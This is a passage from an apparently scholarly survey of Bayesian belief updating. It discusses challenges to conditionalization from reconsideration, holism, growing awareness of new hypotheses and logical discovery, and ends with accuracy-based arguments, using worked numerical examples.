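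Suppose her credence was 0.90 in a tie and 0.05 in a win for each runner. Both wins entail the news that somebody won, so Teller's principle now requires her to give each runner 0.5. Suppose she gives the keener runner 0.7 instead. The news does not favour that runner, since it would also be true if the other runner had won. It prompted her to think again, and the rethinking changed her odds.

One Bayesian reply is that her reconsideration is further evidence. She has learned that somebody won, and also that she has come to think motivation important. If her earlier credence that the more motivated runner won, given both facts, was 0.7, she has conditionalized after all. This may well be how a friend who trusts her judgement should respond to her verdict. But she has to reach the verdict first, by weighing motivation against ability, and she can't do that by asking how much she would trust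 her eventual conclusion.

Saying that she misdescribed her prior helps even less. If she had always given motivation as much weight as she does now, she would hardly have found the runners so evenly matched.

A richer prior, with hypotheses about how much motivation matters, cannot help if she learned only that somebody won. Her credence in the keener runner given that somebody won is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, however finely she divides the possibilities behind those numbers. To reach 0.7, she would have had to start with something like 0.07 for the keener runner and 0.03 for the other. So a richer prior that yields 0.7 must either contradict the odds she actually had or add something else for her to learn.

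### A rule that moves with the sample

The remaining example concerns a formula from Carnap's later work. Suppose balls come in k colours and an agent has seen s red ones among n. Her credence that the next is red should be

(s + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The parameter λ determines how slowly she moves away from her initial equal credences in the colours. With two colours and λ = 2, the formula gives de Finetti's (s + 1)/(n + 2).

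Bacchus and colleagues consider an agent who sets λ to the square root of the sample size. One statistical reason to do this, at least with two colours, is that it makes her expected squared error in estimating the proportion of red balls the same whatever that proportion is. But λ then changes as she draws more balls. Her current λ commits her to a credence of 0.500 after the next draw, but once she makes that draw, her rule yields 0.492.

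These figures result if, for instance, there are four colours and she has drawn four balls, two of them red. Her λ is 2, so her credence that the sixth ball is red, given that the fifth is, equals (3 + 0.5)/(5 + 2) = 0.500. If the fifth ball is red, λ becomes √5 (about 2.24), and her credence that the sixth will be red becomes (3 + 0.56)/(5 + 2.24) = 0.492. An opponent who knows her rule can use Lewis's bets against her. Her credence in a red fifth ball is 2.5/6, so she is sure to lose about a third of a cent on a $1 ticket.

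Here the agent fixes her rule in advance, and she still violates conditionalization. She could escape the loss by adopting a belief function that agrees with her rule at every step. She can construct one by multiplying the successive credences together, but it makes the order of the draws matter. If she starts with a credence of 1/4 in red, her credence is 0.049 in the sequence red, red, other and 0.037 in the sequence red, other, red. She would have to give up exchangeability even though she has learned nothing about the balls that justifies doing so.

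Lewis's bets do not work against the woman who watched the race, since nobody could have predicted her change of mind.

### Agents who start out incoherent

Bacchus and colleagues also argue that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability can never become coherent by conditionalizing. Suppose the bookmaker posts 0.50 for a wet track, 0.30 for a wet track and a win, and 0.30 for a wet track and a loss. The last two should sum to 0.50 but sum to 0.60. When she learns that the track is wet, she divides both by 0.50 and gets 0.60 and 0.60, which should sum to 1 but sum to 1.20. Rescaling her credences preserves the faulty proportions among them, so the error remains, and dividing by 0.50 doubles it from 0.10 to 0.20.

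New evidence sometimes removes an agent's arithmetic mistake. If her only mistake is in the prices she set for a dry track, rain will remove it. But she can't rely on evidence to correct every mistake, so sooner or later she must change a number for some other reason. In *Giving up Certainties*, Kyburg (1991) thinks that no large set of probability assessments is likely to be consistent. He considers the ratio P(A and B)/P(B), the conditional credence that the classical picture tells her to keep, among the most natural things to adjust.

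A defender can answer that conditionalization applies only to agents who are already coherent. This protects the rule for ideal agents, but it means that every real person needs another way to change her conditional credences, at least until they are coherent.

Kyburg also describes how someone who believes that all swans are white might abandon that generalization. If a student reports a black swan, this person will assume that the student made a mistake. When many people report black swans, he gives up the generalization, because keeping it would mean accepting too many improbable errors. The student's report now looks accurate.

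A fixed belief function can produce the same reversal. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 that all swans are white. She thinks each student has a 1% chance of reporting a black swan if all swans are white, and a 30% chance otherwise. One report lowers her credence to 0.77, so she still blames the student. A second lowers it to 0.10, and she will probably reconsider whether the first student was wrong. She has changed her view of the first report without changing any conditional credence. Conditionalization fails only if she had been certain that all swans are white, as Kyburg allows people to be about what they accept. His own method is largely fixed in advance, since it applies rules of acceptance to a person's whole experience. However, he suggests that the probability required for acceptance should depend on what is at stake.

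### Holism and rigidity

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem for agents who have only learned more about the conditions in which they made an observation, and have not changed their minds about anything. He began from confirmational holism, the view that the right response to an experience depends on one's background beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be false, one may have to withdraw the response.

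Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* describes Sabeen, who is about to look at a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% sure that the lighting is normal. The alternative is a trick light, which can make the cube look either colour, whatever colour it really is. A coin toss decided the colour and a die decided the lighting, so she regards them as independent. She sees what looks like a red cube and becomes confident that it is red. Then she notices the trick light, and her credence in red should go back to 0.5.

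Suppose she updated by Jeffrey's rule on the propositions "red" and "green", and what she saw raised her credence in red to 0.95. By rigidity, her credence in a trick light is still 0.1 given a red cube and 0.1 given a green one. She still regards colour and lighting as independent, so when she notices the trick light, her credence in red stays at 0.95. Conditionalizing on "the cube is red" would leave her certain that it is red.

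Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, answers that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to propositions for which rigidity clearly fails, and that later discoveries can have their proper effect if one applies the rule to other propositions. Sabeen could, for example, apply it to the combinations of colour and lighting, but that would be what Jeffrey called starting over from scratch.

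She does better to conditionalize on "the cube appears red". Her prior credence that the cube is normally lit and appears red is 0.45, and in that case it is certain to be red. Her prior credence that it is trick-lit and appears red is 0.05, and in that case it is red with probability 0.5. Conditionalizing gives her a credence of (0.45 + 0.025)/0.50 = 0.95 that the cube is red and leaves her credence in the trick light at 0.10, so if she later notices the trick light, her credence that the cube is red returns to 0.5.

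Gallow accepts this result but thinks it only postpones the problem. Sabeen might later learn that someone had slipped her a drug that makes her a bad judge of how things appear. Before she looked, she had no reason to connect the drug with the cube's appearance, so rigidity again prevents the discovery from having any effect. She could retreat to "the cube appears to appear red", and a holist would look for something that undermined that. The regress stops if there is some level at which a person cannot be wrong. Gallow leaves this possibility open and argues only that someone who rejects it cannot rely on conditionalization or Jeffrey's rule. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is any problem for Jeffrey's rule or for the two rival theories of uncertain belief to which Weisberg had extended it.

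### Evidence that depends on a theory

On Gallow's own account, Sabeen's experience tells her what her evidence is if a given theory is true. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If there is a trick light, she has no evidence about its colour. For theories t₁, t₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, with corresponding evidence e₁, e₂ and so on, the rule is

new P(H) = P(H|t₁ and e₁) × P(t₁) + P(H|t₂ and e₂) × P(t₂) + …

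Sabeen's credence in red becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Her credence in red given a trick light is still 0.5, so noticing the trick light returns her credence in red to 0.5.

This differs from learning the proposition "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". Conditionalizing on that proposition would rule out a normally lit green cube and raise her credence in a trick light from 0.10 to 0.18, although a trick light was no more likely to make the cube look red than green. It would also expose her to a Dutch book, because her credence in normal lighting would fall from 9/10 to 9/11 whichever colour she saw. An opponent could sell her a ticket for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 after she looks.

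Under Gallow's rule, her credence in normal lighting does not change, and this Dutch book fails. The Lewis–Teller bets also fail, because they require that she might become certain that the cube is green and normally lit, and she never will. Her two possible new belief functions, one for each colour she might see, also average to her old one, as Huttegger's test requires.

In its simple form, the rule never lets evidence count for or against the background theories. Gallow adds a correction by which theories gain or lose credence on evidence that, according to all of them, she has received. If the trick light were twice as likely to make the cube look red as green, seeing red would raise her credence in it from 0.10 to about 0.13. Under the simple rule, the order of her experiences can also affect the result. Gallow removes this dependence by having her apply the rule each time to her initial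 belief function and all her evidence together.

That makes the method as fixed in advance as de Finetti's. Sabeen's credences conditional on what she has seen may change, but her initial function and the rule determine every change. An experience also permanently determines what her evidence is under each theory. If, without learning anything new, she came to think she had misjudged what trick lights can do, the rule would not specify how she should revise.

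### When the conditionalizer loses money

Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, uses the betting argument for conditionalization against it. Lewis had required that the things an agent might learn exclude one another. Suppose instead that they can overlap. An object in the next room is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and an agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/3. A reliable friend tells her that she will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere. Whichever she learns, conditionalizing leaves two possibilities and raises her credence in a green sphere to 1/2. An opponent can buy from her now, for 33 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the object is a green sphere, and sell it back to her later for 50 cents.

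If the friend had told her that she would learn the object's colour, conditionalizing would have been the only safe plan. The Dutch book argument therefore makes the right response to "it is green" depend on what else she might have learned, whereas conditionalization, as usually understood, makes it depend only on her prior and what she did learn. Gallow concludes that the argument cannot support the rule. Teller's qualitative principle avoids this difficulty because it does not refer to the alternatives.

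She could avoid the loss by conditionalizing on the fact that she *learned* that the object is green. If a coin toss decides which fact she learns about a green sphere, the green sphere keeps half its credence, 1/6, while the green cube keeps its full 1/3. When these are normalized, her credence in a green sphere is still 1/3.

But this assumes that she knows exactly what she has learned, and Gallow uses an argument from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to show that people often don't. Someone who glimpses a distant, unmarked clock learns that the hand lies within a certain range. She also knows that the hand is never exactly at either end of the range she learns this way. If she knew exactly which range she had learned, she could rule out its end points, and so would have learned a narrower range than we supposed.

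Gallow offers no replacement rule. Someone who gives up conditionalization here but still tries to avoid Dutch books would have even more to settle in advance, because her plan for each piece of evidence would have to take into account all the other evidence she might have received.

### Learning how something is true

Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, objects to rigidity because we often learn that a proposition is true while getting some idea of what makes it true. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and an agent has bet that all three land heads. She then learns that Al's or Betty's coin landed heads. Her credence in three heads was 1/8 and her credence that Al's or Betty's coin would land heads was 3/4, so conditionalizing raises her credence in three heads to 1/6.

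That is right if somebody just holds up a sign stating that the two coins did not both land tails. Suppose instead that she sees one of the two land heads and cannot tell whose it is. The other is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and so is Cleo's, so her credence in three heads should be 1/4. Or suppose she twice glimpses one of the two coins showing heads, and thinks it equally likely that she saw the same coin twice or two different coins. Her credence that Al's and Betty's both landed heads is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and her credence in three heads is 3/8.

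Yablo's rule, active conditioning, takes an average over the facts that the experience may have presented to her:

new P(H) = the sum, over each such fact, of new P(the experience presented it) × old P(H | the experience presented it).

When she sees one coin, she gives credence 1/2 to its being Al's and 1/2 to its being Betty's. Her credence in three heads was 1/4 given either, so the average is 1/4.

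The obvious reply is that she learned more than "Al's or Betty's". If she saw the coin on the left land heads, conditionalizing on that also gives 1/4. Yablo grants that one can nearly always find a richer proposition that gives the desired answer, but he regards most of these as just-so stories, devised afterwards and useless for guidance. The complaint is unfair in the one-coin case, where the richer proposition is short and obvious. It is more persuasive for the two glimpses, where the proposition would have to cover how the coins looked and how much time passed between them, and the agent would need a prior opinion about what all that indicated.

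Yablo also does not think it enough to restrict conditionalization to evidence that gives no hint of how it is true. One can tell whether evidence gives such a hint only if one already knows what one's new credences should be, so the restricted rule would amount to conditionalizing except when doing so gives the wrong credences.

Active conditioning can even distinguish between logically equivalent statements. In an example from the philosopher Stephan Krämer, a doctor says, "Your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken." This is true in exactly the same cases as "Your ankle is sprained." If you think a break is as likely as not, and independent of a sprain, conditionalizing on the doctor's statement leaves your credence in a break at 0.5. On Yablo's rule, if you think the doctor is equally likely to have detected only a sprain or both injuries, your credence in a break rises to 1/2 × 1/2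 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.75. A Bayesian will say that the doctor's choice of words was itself evidence, which seems a natural description. Yablo admits that Bayesians can reply this way, but he considers it a step back towards treating bare appearances as our evidence.

Active conditioning is only partly fixed in advance. The experience supplies new credences about what it presented, which nobody need have foreseen. But the rule is still rigid in that the agent keeps her old credences in H given each thing the experience might have presented. She can be unsure which coin she saw, but she cannot reconsider what seeing Al's coin would show. The woman who watched the race had no doubt about what she had learned, so neither active conditioning nor Gallow's rule would allow her to favour the keener runner.

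## Hypotheses nobody had thought of

The woman who watched the race already had credences about both runners when she reconsidered them. But sometimes an agent's belief function has no entry for the idea that changes her mind, because she has never thought of it. Lewis discussed this case in his 1997 introduction to his old handout. Suppose someone divides her credence among three hypotheses and "none of the above", then notices that the last of these includes a fourth hypothesis that is much nicer than the other three. Lewis thought she would be wise to shift some credence to it.

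Suppose her credences in the first three hypotheses are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, which leaves 0.10 for all the others, including the new hypothesis, H4. She has observed nothing new, so conditionalization doesn't change the 0.10, and her credence in H4 when she discovers it can't be higher than that. If she follows Lewis's advice, her credence in H4 might be 0.50.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | None of these |
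|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.10 |
| H4 takes credence only from the 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| H4 takes credence from everything | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Lewis's ideal agent, who changes his beliefs only by conditionalizing, never makes the change in the bottom row. Lewis denied that this makes the agent pig-headed, because he has no conceptual discoveries left to make, having "made them all in his cradle". The rest of us are not so clever and would be unwise to copy him, since we may need one departure from ideal rationality to compensate for another.

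This is a large concession, because someone who has just thought of H4 can't defend keeping her old credences by pointing out that an ideal agent would keep his. The ideal agent had already considered H4 when he chose his credences.

### The catch-all

In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony gave the name "catch-all hypothesis" to "none of the above", which covers every possibility an inquirer is not explicitly considering, including those nobody has imagined. In 1992 the philosopher John Earman discussed the trouble this hypothesis causes as the problem of new theories, which Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Earman thought that people constantly think of new possibilities, in conversations with friends, in idle speculation and even in dreams.

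If the credence for every new theory must come from the catch-all, less is left for each later theory. Suppose the catch-all starts at 0.10 and each new theory gets half of what remains. The first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets about 0.0001, however good it is. An inquirer could start with a much higher credence in the catch-all, but then she would begin with little confidence in any theory she can state.

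The probability of the catch-all is also hard to set. Wesley Salmon, quoted in de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thought that nobody could evaluate it reliably, because the catch-all stands for all the hypotheses that people have not yet thought of. Gelman and Shalizi pointed out that the catch-all is also too vague to update. Shimony therefore confined probabilities to a single investigation, which sets the range of hypotheses they cover. This fits Putnam's picture of scientists who test hypotheses as people propose them, but it gives up having one belief function for everything.

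De Canson thinks the critics exaggerate, because one can know a good deal about the catch-all without knowing what it contains. Suppose someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and considers only that it might be a novel or a collection of poems. If she knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think it is something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many once-successful theories were later abandoned has reason to expect the same of today's. De Canson adds that an outsider who knows supersymmetry and quantum gravity only by name may understand them no better than "some other theory". If having a credence in a theory required understanding it, the outsider could have no credences in them either.

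This defence suggests a way to make Lewis's shift without revising the belief function. Suppose the agent had considered beforehand whether a much nicer rival would turn up. Her credence that one would was 1/6. Her credence in the catch-all was 0.55 on the supposition that one did, and 0.01 on the supposition that none did. These figures average to her actual credence in the catch-all:

1/6 × 0.55 + 5/6 × 0.01 = 0.10.

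When H4 occurs to her, she conditionalizes on the fact that a nicer rival has turned up, and her credence that H1, H2 and H3 are all false rises to 0.55, as in the bottom row of the table. But she still has to divide that 0.55 between H4 and the remaining possibilities, and none of her earlier credences determines that H4 should get 0.50 of the 0.55. She also has to judge that H4 is much nicer than its rivals, which she can do only after she has thought of H4.

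### Keeping the old odds

Conditionalization removes possibilities and keeps the odds between those that are left. *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, applies the same idea to adding possibilities. If A and B are mutually exclusive possibilities that the agent had already considered, and she gave both some credence, then

new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B).

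Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. Their main assumption is that a person who becomes aware of new consequences keeps her old preferences on the supposition that one of the old states of the world obtains. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø explain that her attitude to risk also stays the same, so one can predict something about her new preferences from her old ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize the result to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

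*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) describes how the philosopher Richard Bradley defends the rule for two kinds of discovery. In a refinement, the agent splits an old possibility into finer ones. Someone who has a credence of 0.2 in cold, cloudy weather tomorrow may realize that such weather could be humid or not humid. Bradley sees no reason for her to change the 0.2. She only has to divide it between the two finer possibilities. In an expansion, the agent adds a possibility that excludes the old ones. Someone who thinks cold rain is four times as likely as cold snow may then realize that it might be misty. She may lower both credences to make room for mist, but she should still consider rain four times as likely as snow.

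Whether the rule permits Lewis's shift depends on which kind of discovery H4 is. If H4 refines the catch-all, the agent's four old possibilities must keep their odds of 4:3:2:1. H4 and the remaining catch-all must then share 0.10, so the rule forbids the bottom row of the table. If H4 is an addition, because the agent had no real opinion about anything except the three hypotheses she could name, the rule only requires her to keep those three at 4:3:2. The bottom row does this, but so would a row that gave H4 0.01 or 0.99, so the rule leaves open how much credence H4 should receive.

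### Possibilities that bear on old ones

The rule also fails in cases where the agent's credence in the new hypothesis is not the main issue. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him, and he comes to doubt the affair.

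Suppose his odds of an affair versus a warm friendship were 1 to 9 before the visit. He thought such a visit had a probability of 0.50 if they were having an affair and 0.01 if they were just friends, so seeing it moved his odds to 50 to 9. Once he thinks of the party, he realizes that friends might well make such a visit. If he had used 0.10 instead of 0.01, his odds would now be 5 to 9, but Reverse Bayesianism requires him to keep them at 50 to 9.

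His mistake was in a conditional credence. He had judged how likely the visit would be if the two were friends by considering the reasons he could think of, and he had missed one. Nobody has told him there is a party, so he has learned no new fact about his partner, but he now has good reason to weigh the old evidence differently.

Steele and Stefánsson also give an example of refinement. Someone is going to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening, and she wonders whether tonight's will be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she had thought the two genres equally likely. If she is now 80% sure that the language is easy, and her credence in a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given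 difficult language, her credence in a thriller becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A defender of the rule can say that she should have drawn this conclusion earlier, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she was missing part of the argument until she thought of the difficulty of the language. A defender can also divide the change into two steps. She first adds the new possibilities while keeping the old odds, and then changes the odds. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that could justify the second one.

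Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, which requires the agent's new credences, on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true, to equal her old credences. In the cinema example, the difficulty of the language only splits the old possibilities, so one of them is certain to be true. The weaker rule therefore also forbids the move from 0.50 to 0.62. They leave open whether a rational agent can violate this rule when she adds a possibility. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the credences a discovery affects from those it doesn't.

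### Two discoveries with the same form

Mahtani argues against trying to save reverse Bayesianism by listing the cases in which it applies. Mahtani's two examples have the same form but need different answers.

In the first example, you are staying at a flat that your friend Bob rents from a live-in landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 1/2 that it is the landlord and 1/2 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that it is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. Your credence is 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

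If you keep all the old odds, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, which leaves no credence for the other tenant. "Lion" and "tails" must also remain equally likely, which leaves none for Stonehenge. So you have to let some of the odds change, and it seems clear which ones.

| | Before | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Another tenant | – | 1/3 |
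| Heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Tails with a lion | 1/2 | a little under 1/2 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | – | a little over 0 |

In the singer example, you keep the odds between the landlord and Bob, and your credence in a tenant rises. In the coin example, you keep the odds between heads and tails, and your credence in a lion falls. An earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's work restricted reverse Bayesianism to pairs of propositions to which the discovery is irrelevant by a formal test. Mahtani shows that this version gives the right result for the singer. But for the coin, it requires heads and a lion to stay equally likely, so your credence in tails would rise above 1/2 merely because there are two designs.

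Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing a discovery into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities she is aware of, then extends her credences to the new set. According to Roussos, Mahtani's examples show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second.

Mahtani concludes that the agent must have had some attitude to the new possibility before she consciously considered it. Suppose the singer shouts that he and Bob are both tenants. You will be only mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the building looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed in the flat and nobody has ever mentioned another tenant. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, so the difference must come from dispositions you already had. If these dispositions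 count as credences, you may have conditionalized after all, perhaps on something in the sound of the singing.

This is plausible for tenants and coins, which are familiar kinds of thing. It is harder to believe that physicists before Einstein had a disposition that amounted to a credence in special relativity. Mahtani does not claim that the account covers radically new concepts.

### Bayesians with an open mind

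In 2016 Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn turned Shimony's idea into a method they call open-minded Bayesianism. The inquirer gives the catch-all an indefinite credence or none, and works with her credences on the supposition that one of the explicit hypotheses is true. In Lewis's example, these conditional credences are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the inquirer separates it from the old catch-all and keeps the odds among the old hypotheses the same.

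If a conditionalizing agent gives the true statistical hypothesis some credence from the start, she is certain to end up making nearly the same predictions as someone who knows it. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agent can lose this guarantee even if the truth is among her hypotheses. This can happen if people never stop proposing false hypotheses made to fit the data.

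Suppose a fair coin has been tossed twenty times, and someone then proposes that it was bound to produce exactly this sequence and will land heads from now on. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives the sequence a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, and the new hypothesis gives it a probability of 1. Even if an inquirer decides that she would originally have given the new hypothesis only one thousandth of her credence, the odds in its favour are now about 1,050 to 1. A few more tosses will probably refute it, but then someone can propose another hypothesis that fits the longer record.

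Sterkenburg and De Heide restore a form of the guarantee with a forward-looking version of the method. The inquirer limits the initial credence a new hypothesis can receive, and treats the hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability that she did. Old data then count neither for nor against the hypothesis, and it can gain further credence only by predicting later results.

The forward-looking method is a good defence against people who invent hypotheses to fit the record, but it also penalizes people who propose them honestly. H4 may be attractive mainly because it explains something that H1, H2 and H3 left puzzling, and Lewis's agent could not count this in H4's favour. The husband who thinks of the surprise party would also have to wait for new evidence, even though that hypothesis appeals to him mainly because it explains what he has already seen.

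### How much freedom a discovery gives

The arguments for conditionalization as a response to evidence do not determine a single way to respond to a new idea. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) examined six of these arguments, some based on bets or decisions and some on accuracy, and found that they lead to three different rules for new ideas.

According to two of the arguments, the agent should adopt whichever update plan has the highest expected value by her present credences. But she can't consciously plan what to do if H4 occurs to her, because she would have to think of it to make the plan. One could treat the plan as a disposition she isn't aware of, or as a device for judging her response afterwards. Even then, she has no credences about the particular ways her awareness might grow, so she can't calculate the plan's expected value, and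 these arguments allow any response.

Two others yield a weak form of Reflection, which requires an agent's present credences to be a weighted average of those she might adopt. This constrains her somewhat when she can foresee which way her credences will change. If she is sure that someone will find a nicer rival, and that her credence in the catch-all will then rise from 0.10 to 0.55, she should raise it now. But when different discoveries might move her in different directions, one strange response can offset another, so that the average still matches her present credences.

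In Pettigrew's example, an agent thinks it equally likely that her friend Jan is on the left or on the right. If she learns to divide the left into socialists and communists, her credence that Jan is on the right will rise to 7/12. If she instead learns to divide the right into social and fiscal conservatives, it will fall to 5/12. Neither response makes much sense, but they average to 1/2, so the rule allows both. If we judge her response only afterwards, we can nearly always imagine another discovery and response that would have balanced it.

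On the remaining two arguments, she must choose the credences that her old ones rate as best. For a refinement, this means keeping all her old credences, which Pettigrew thinks is too strict. Suppose she gives credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, then hears that there are two kinds of liberal. Pettigrew would allow her to give each of the four positions 1/4, since she would have done so if she had known about all four from the start. Her credence that Jan is a liberal then rises to 1/2. This reason is open to doubt, because classifying liberals more finely does not turn anyone into a liberal.

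These last two arguments place no constraint on the new credences after an expansion, because the old credences do not cover every possibility. The discovery may even show that the old credences were faulty. An agent with a credence of 1/3 in each of the three original positions would pay £1 for each of three tickets, one for each position, that pay £3 if Jan holds the position named. At best she gets her £3 back, and she loses it all if Jan turns out to be a leftist, a fourth position she had not considered.

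Pettigrew concludes that discoveries constrain an agent much less than evidence does. Someone who believes that each body of evidence supports exactly one belief function can work out again which one her evidence supports after a discovery, whatever she believed before. But if several are permissible, he argues, an agent's prior has authority for her only because it is how she sees the world. A discovery can make her give up that view, typically because she realizes that she would have started with different credences had she known of the new possibility. She may then choose a new prior over the wider range of possibilities and update it on all her evidence.

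Lewis's agent could reach the bottom row of the table this way. Suppose she would originally have found H4 as plausible as H1, and H4 makes her existing evidence two and a half times as probable as H1 does. Her credence in H4 should then be two and a half times her credence in H1, as it is in that row (0.50 and 0.20).

A new hypothesis usually disturbs only some of an agent's credences. Someone who considers for the first time that Jan might be a leftist has no reason to change her credences about how many white rhinos survive. Evidence can also lead an agent to abandon her prior, but Pettigrew thinks this happens less often, because people have usually considered a piece of evidence before they receive it, and can't do this with a new idea. On this view, there is no norm for when an agent must abandon her prior. This fits how people respond to unfamiliar ideas, but makes it hard to criticize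 someone who abandons a prior merely because she no longer likes its consequences.

### Discoveries in logic

An agent can also discover what follows from things she already believes. The laws of probability normally require certainty about every logical truth, as they do about the digits of π. One such truth is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. A student who can read the formula but has not finished checking it can surely have some doubt about it without being irrational.

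Hacking allowed for her doubt in the same 1967 paper where he identified the dynamic assumption. A Dutch book produces a loss in every possible case, so its force depends on which cases count as possible. Hacking proposed counting every case the person has not yet ruled out. If the student charges 90 cents for a ticket on Peirce's law that pays $1 if it is true, she is bound to lose 10 cents. But she has not ruled out the case in which the law is false and she keeps the 90 cents, so by Hacking's standard she is not irrational.

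In 1983 Daniel Garber used a similar idea to address the problem of old evidence, which Glymour had raised along with the problem of new theories. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if a physicist is already certain of the evidence, E, then P(H|E) equals P(H), where H is the theory, so E can't raise her credence in H. Garber's answer is that her credence rises because she learns that H entails E.

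Suppose her credence in the theory is 0.20. She thinks there is a probability of 0.60 that it will turn out to entail the right orbit if it is true, and 0.20 if it is false. When she works out that it does, her credence in the theory rises to

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.43.

On Garber's approach, an agent conditionalizes on a logical discovery, and her belief function stays the same. But that function must already have included credences about the theory and what it entails. Someone who first hears of the theory together with the calculation of Mercury's orbit has no earlier credence in the theory to raise, so she is in the position of Lewis's agent. Philosophers still dispute the approach. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017) lists a new version from 2015 by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and a 2017 paper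 in which Howson advises against the approach in the title.

Pettigrew has extended Hacking's approach to cover learning. An agent can rule out cases by calculating just as by observing, and should then conditionalize on what is left. Pettigrew also explains when ignorance of logic is irrational, using Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/10 that a certain distant digit of π is 7, and someone offers her a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if it is. If she has to decide at once, she should decline, since the ticket is worth 10 cents to her. If she can calculate the digit first, there is a 1/10 chance that she will buy the ticket and gain 80 cents, so the calculation is worth 8 cents. She should do it if she values the time and effort at less than that, and can reasonably skip it if she values them at more.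 An agent who could calculate without any time or effort would have no excuse for ignorance of logic, so ideal agents must still be certain of every logical truth. Ordinary agents can weigh the effort of a calculation against its expected benefit because they can state the question before they know the answer, but they can't do this for a particular hypothesis that hasn't yet occurred to them.

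## Accuracy arguments and whether past credences bind, since 2006

Many philosophers doubt that a gambler's losses have much bearing on what it is reasonable to believe, so a newer defence of conditionalization relies on scoring credences by their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved that if the score meets certain conditions, an agent should expect conditionalization to give her more accurate credences than any other updating rule.

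The best-known score is squared error, the penalty that van Fraassen's Peter imagined. A credence of x in a win loses (1 − x)² points if the horse wins and x² if it loses. The bookmaker's morning credence in a win on a wet track is 0.60. Supposing the track is wet, she therefore expects a credence of x to lose

0.60(1 − x)² + 0.40x² = 0.24 + (x − 0.60)².

On a wet track, moving to 0.60 has an expected loss of 0.24, and moving to 0.40 or 0.80 has an expected loss of 0.28. On a dry track, the best credence is 0.30, with an expected loss of 0.21. Her plan to conditionalize therefore has an expected loss of 0.225. If she never looked at the track and stayed at 0.45, her expected loss would be 0.2475. If she planned to post 40 cents on a wet track and 30 cents on a dry one, it would be 0.245, so that plan would lose eight ninths of the benefit of looking.

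The choice of score matters. If the loss for a credence were its distance from the truth, the bookmaker's expected loss on a wet track from having credence x in a win would be 0.60(1 − x) + 0.40x, which is lowest when x is 1. She would do best to become certain of a win that she thinks only 60% likely. Greaves and Wallace exclude such scores by requiring strict propriety, which means that every coherent belief function assigns itself a lower expected loss than it assigns any other function.

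They also exclude the plan of being certain that the horse will win whenever it is going to win, and certain that it will lose whenever it isn't. Topey explains in *Best Laid Plans* that they exclude this plan because it would require an agent to respond to information she does not have. They also assume that she should minimize her expected loss, which not everyone accepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow have shown that a popular theory of choice that gives extra weight to bad outcomes leads to a different plan for updating.

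### The afternoon's expectations

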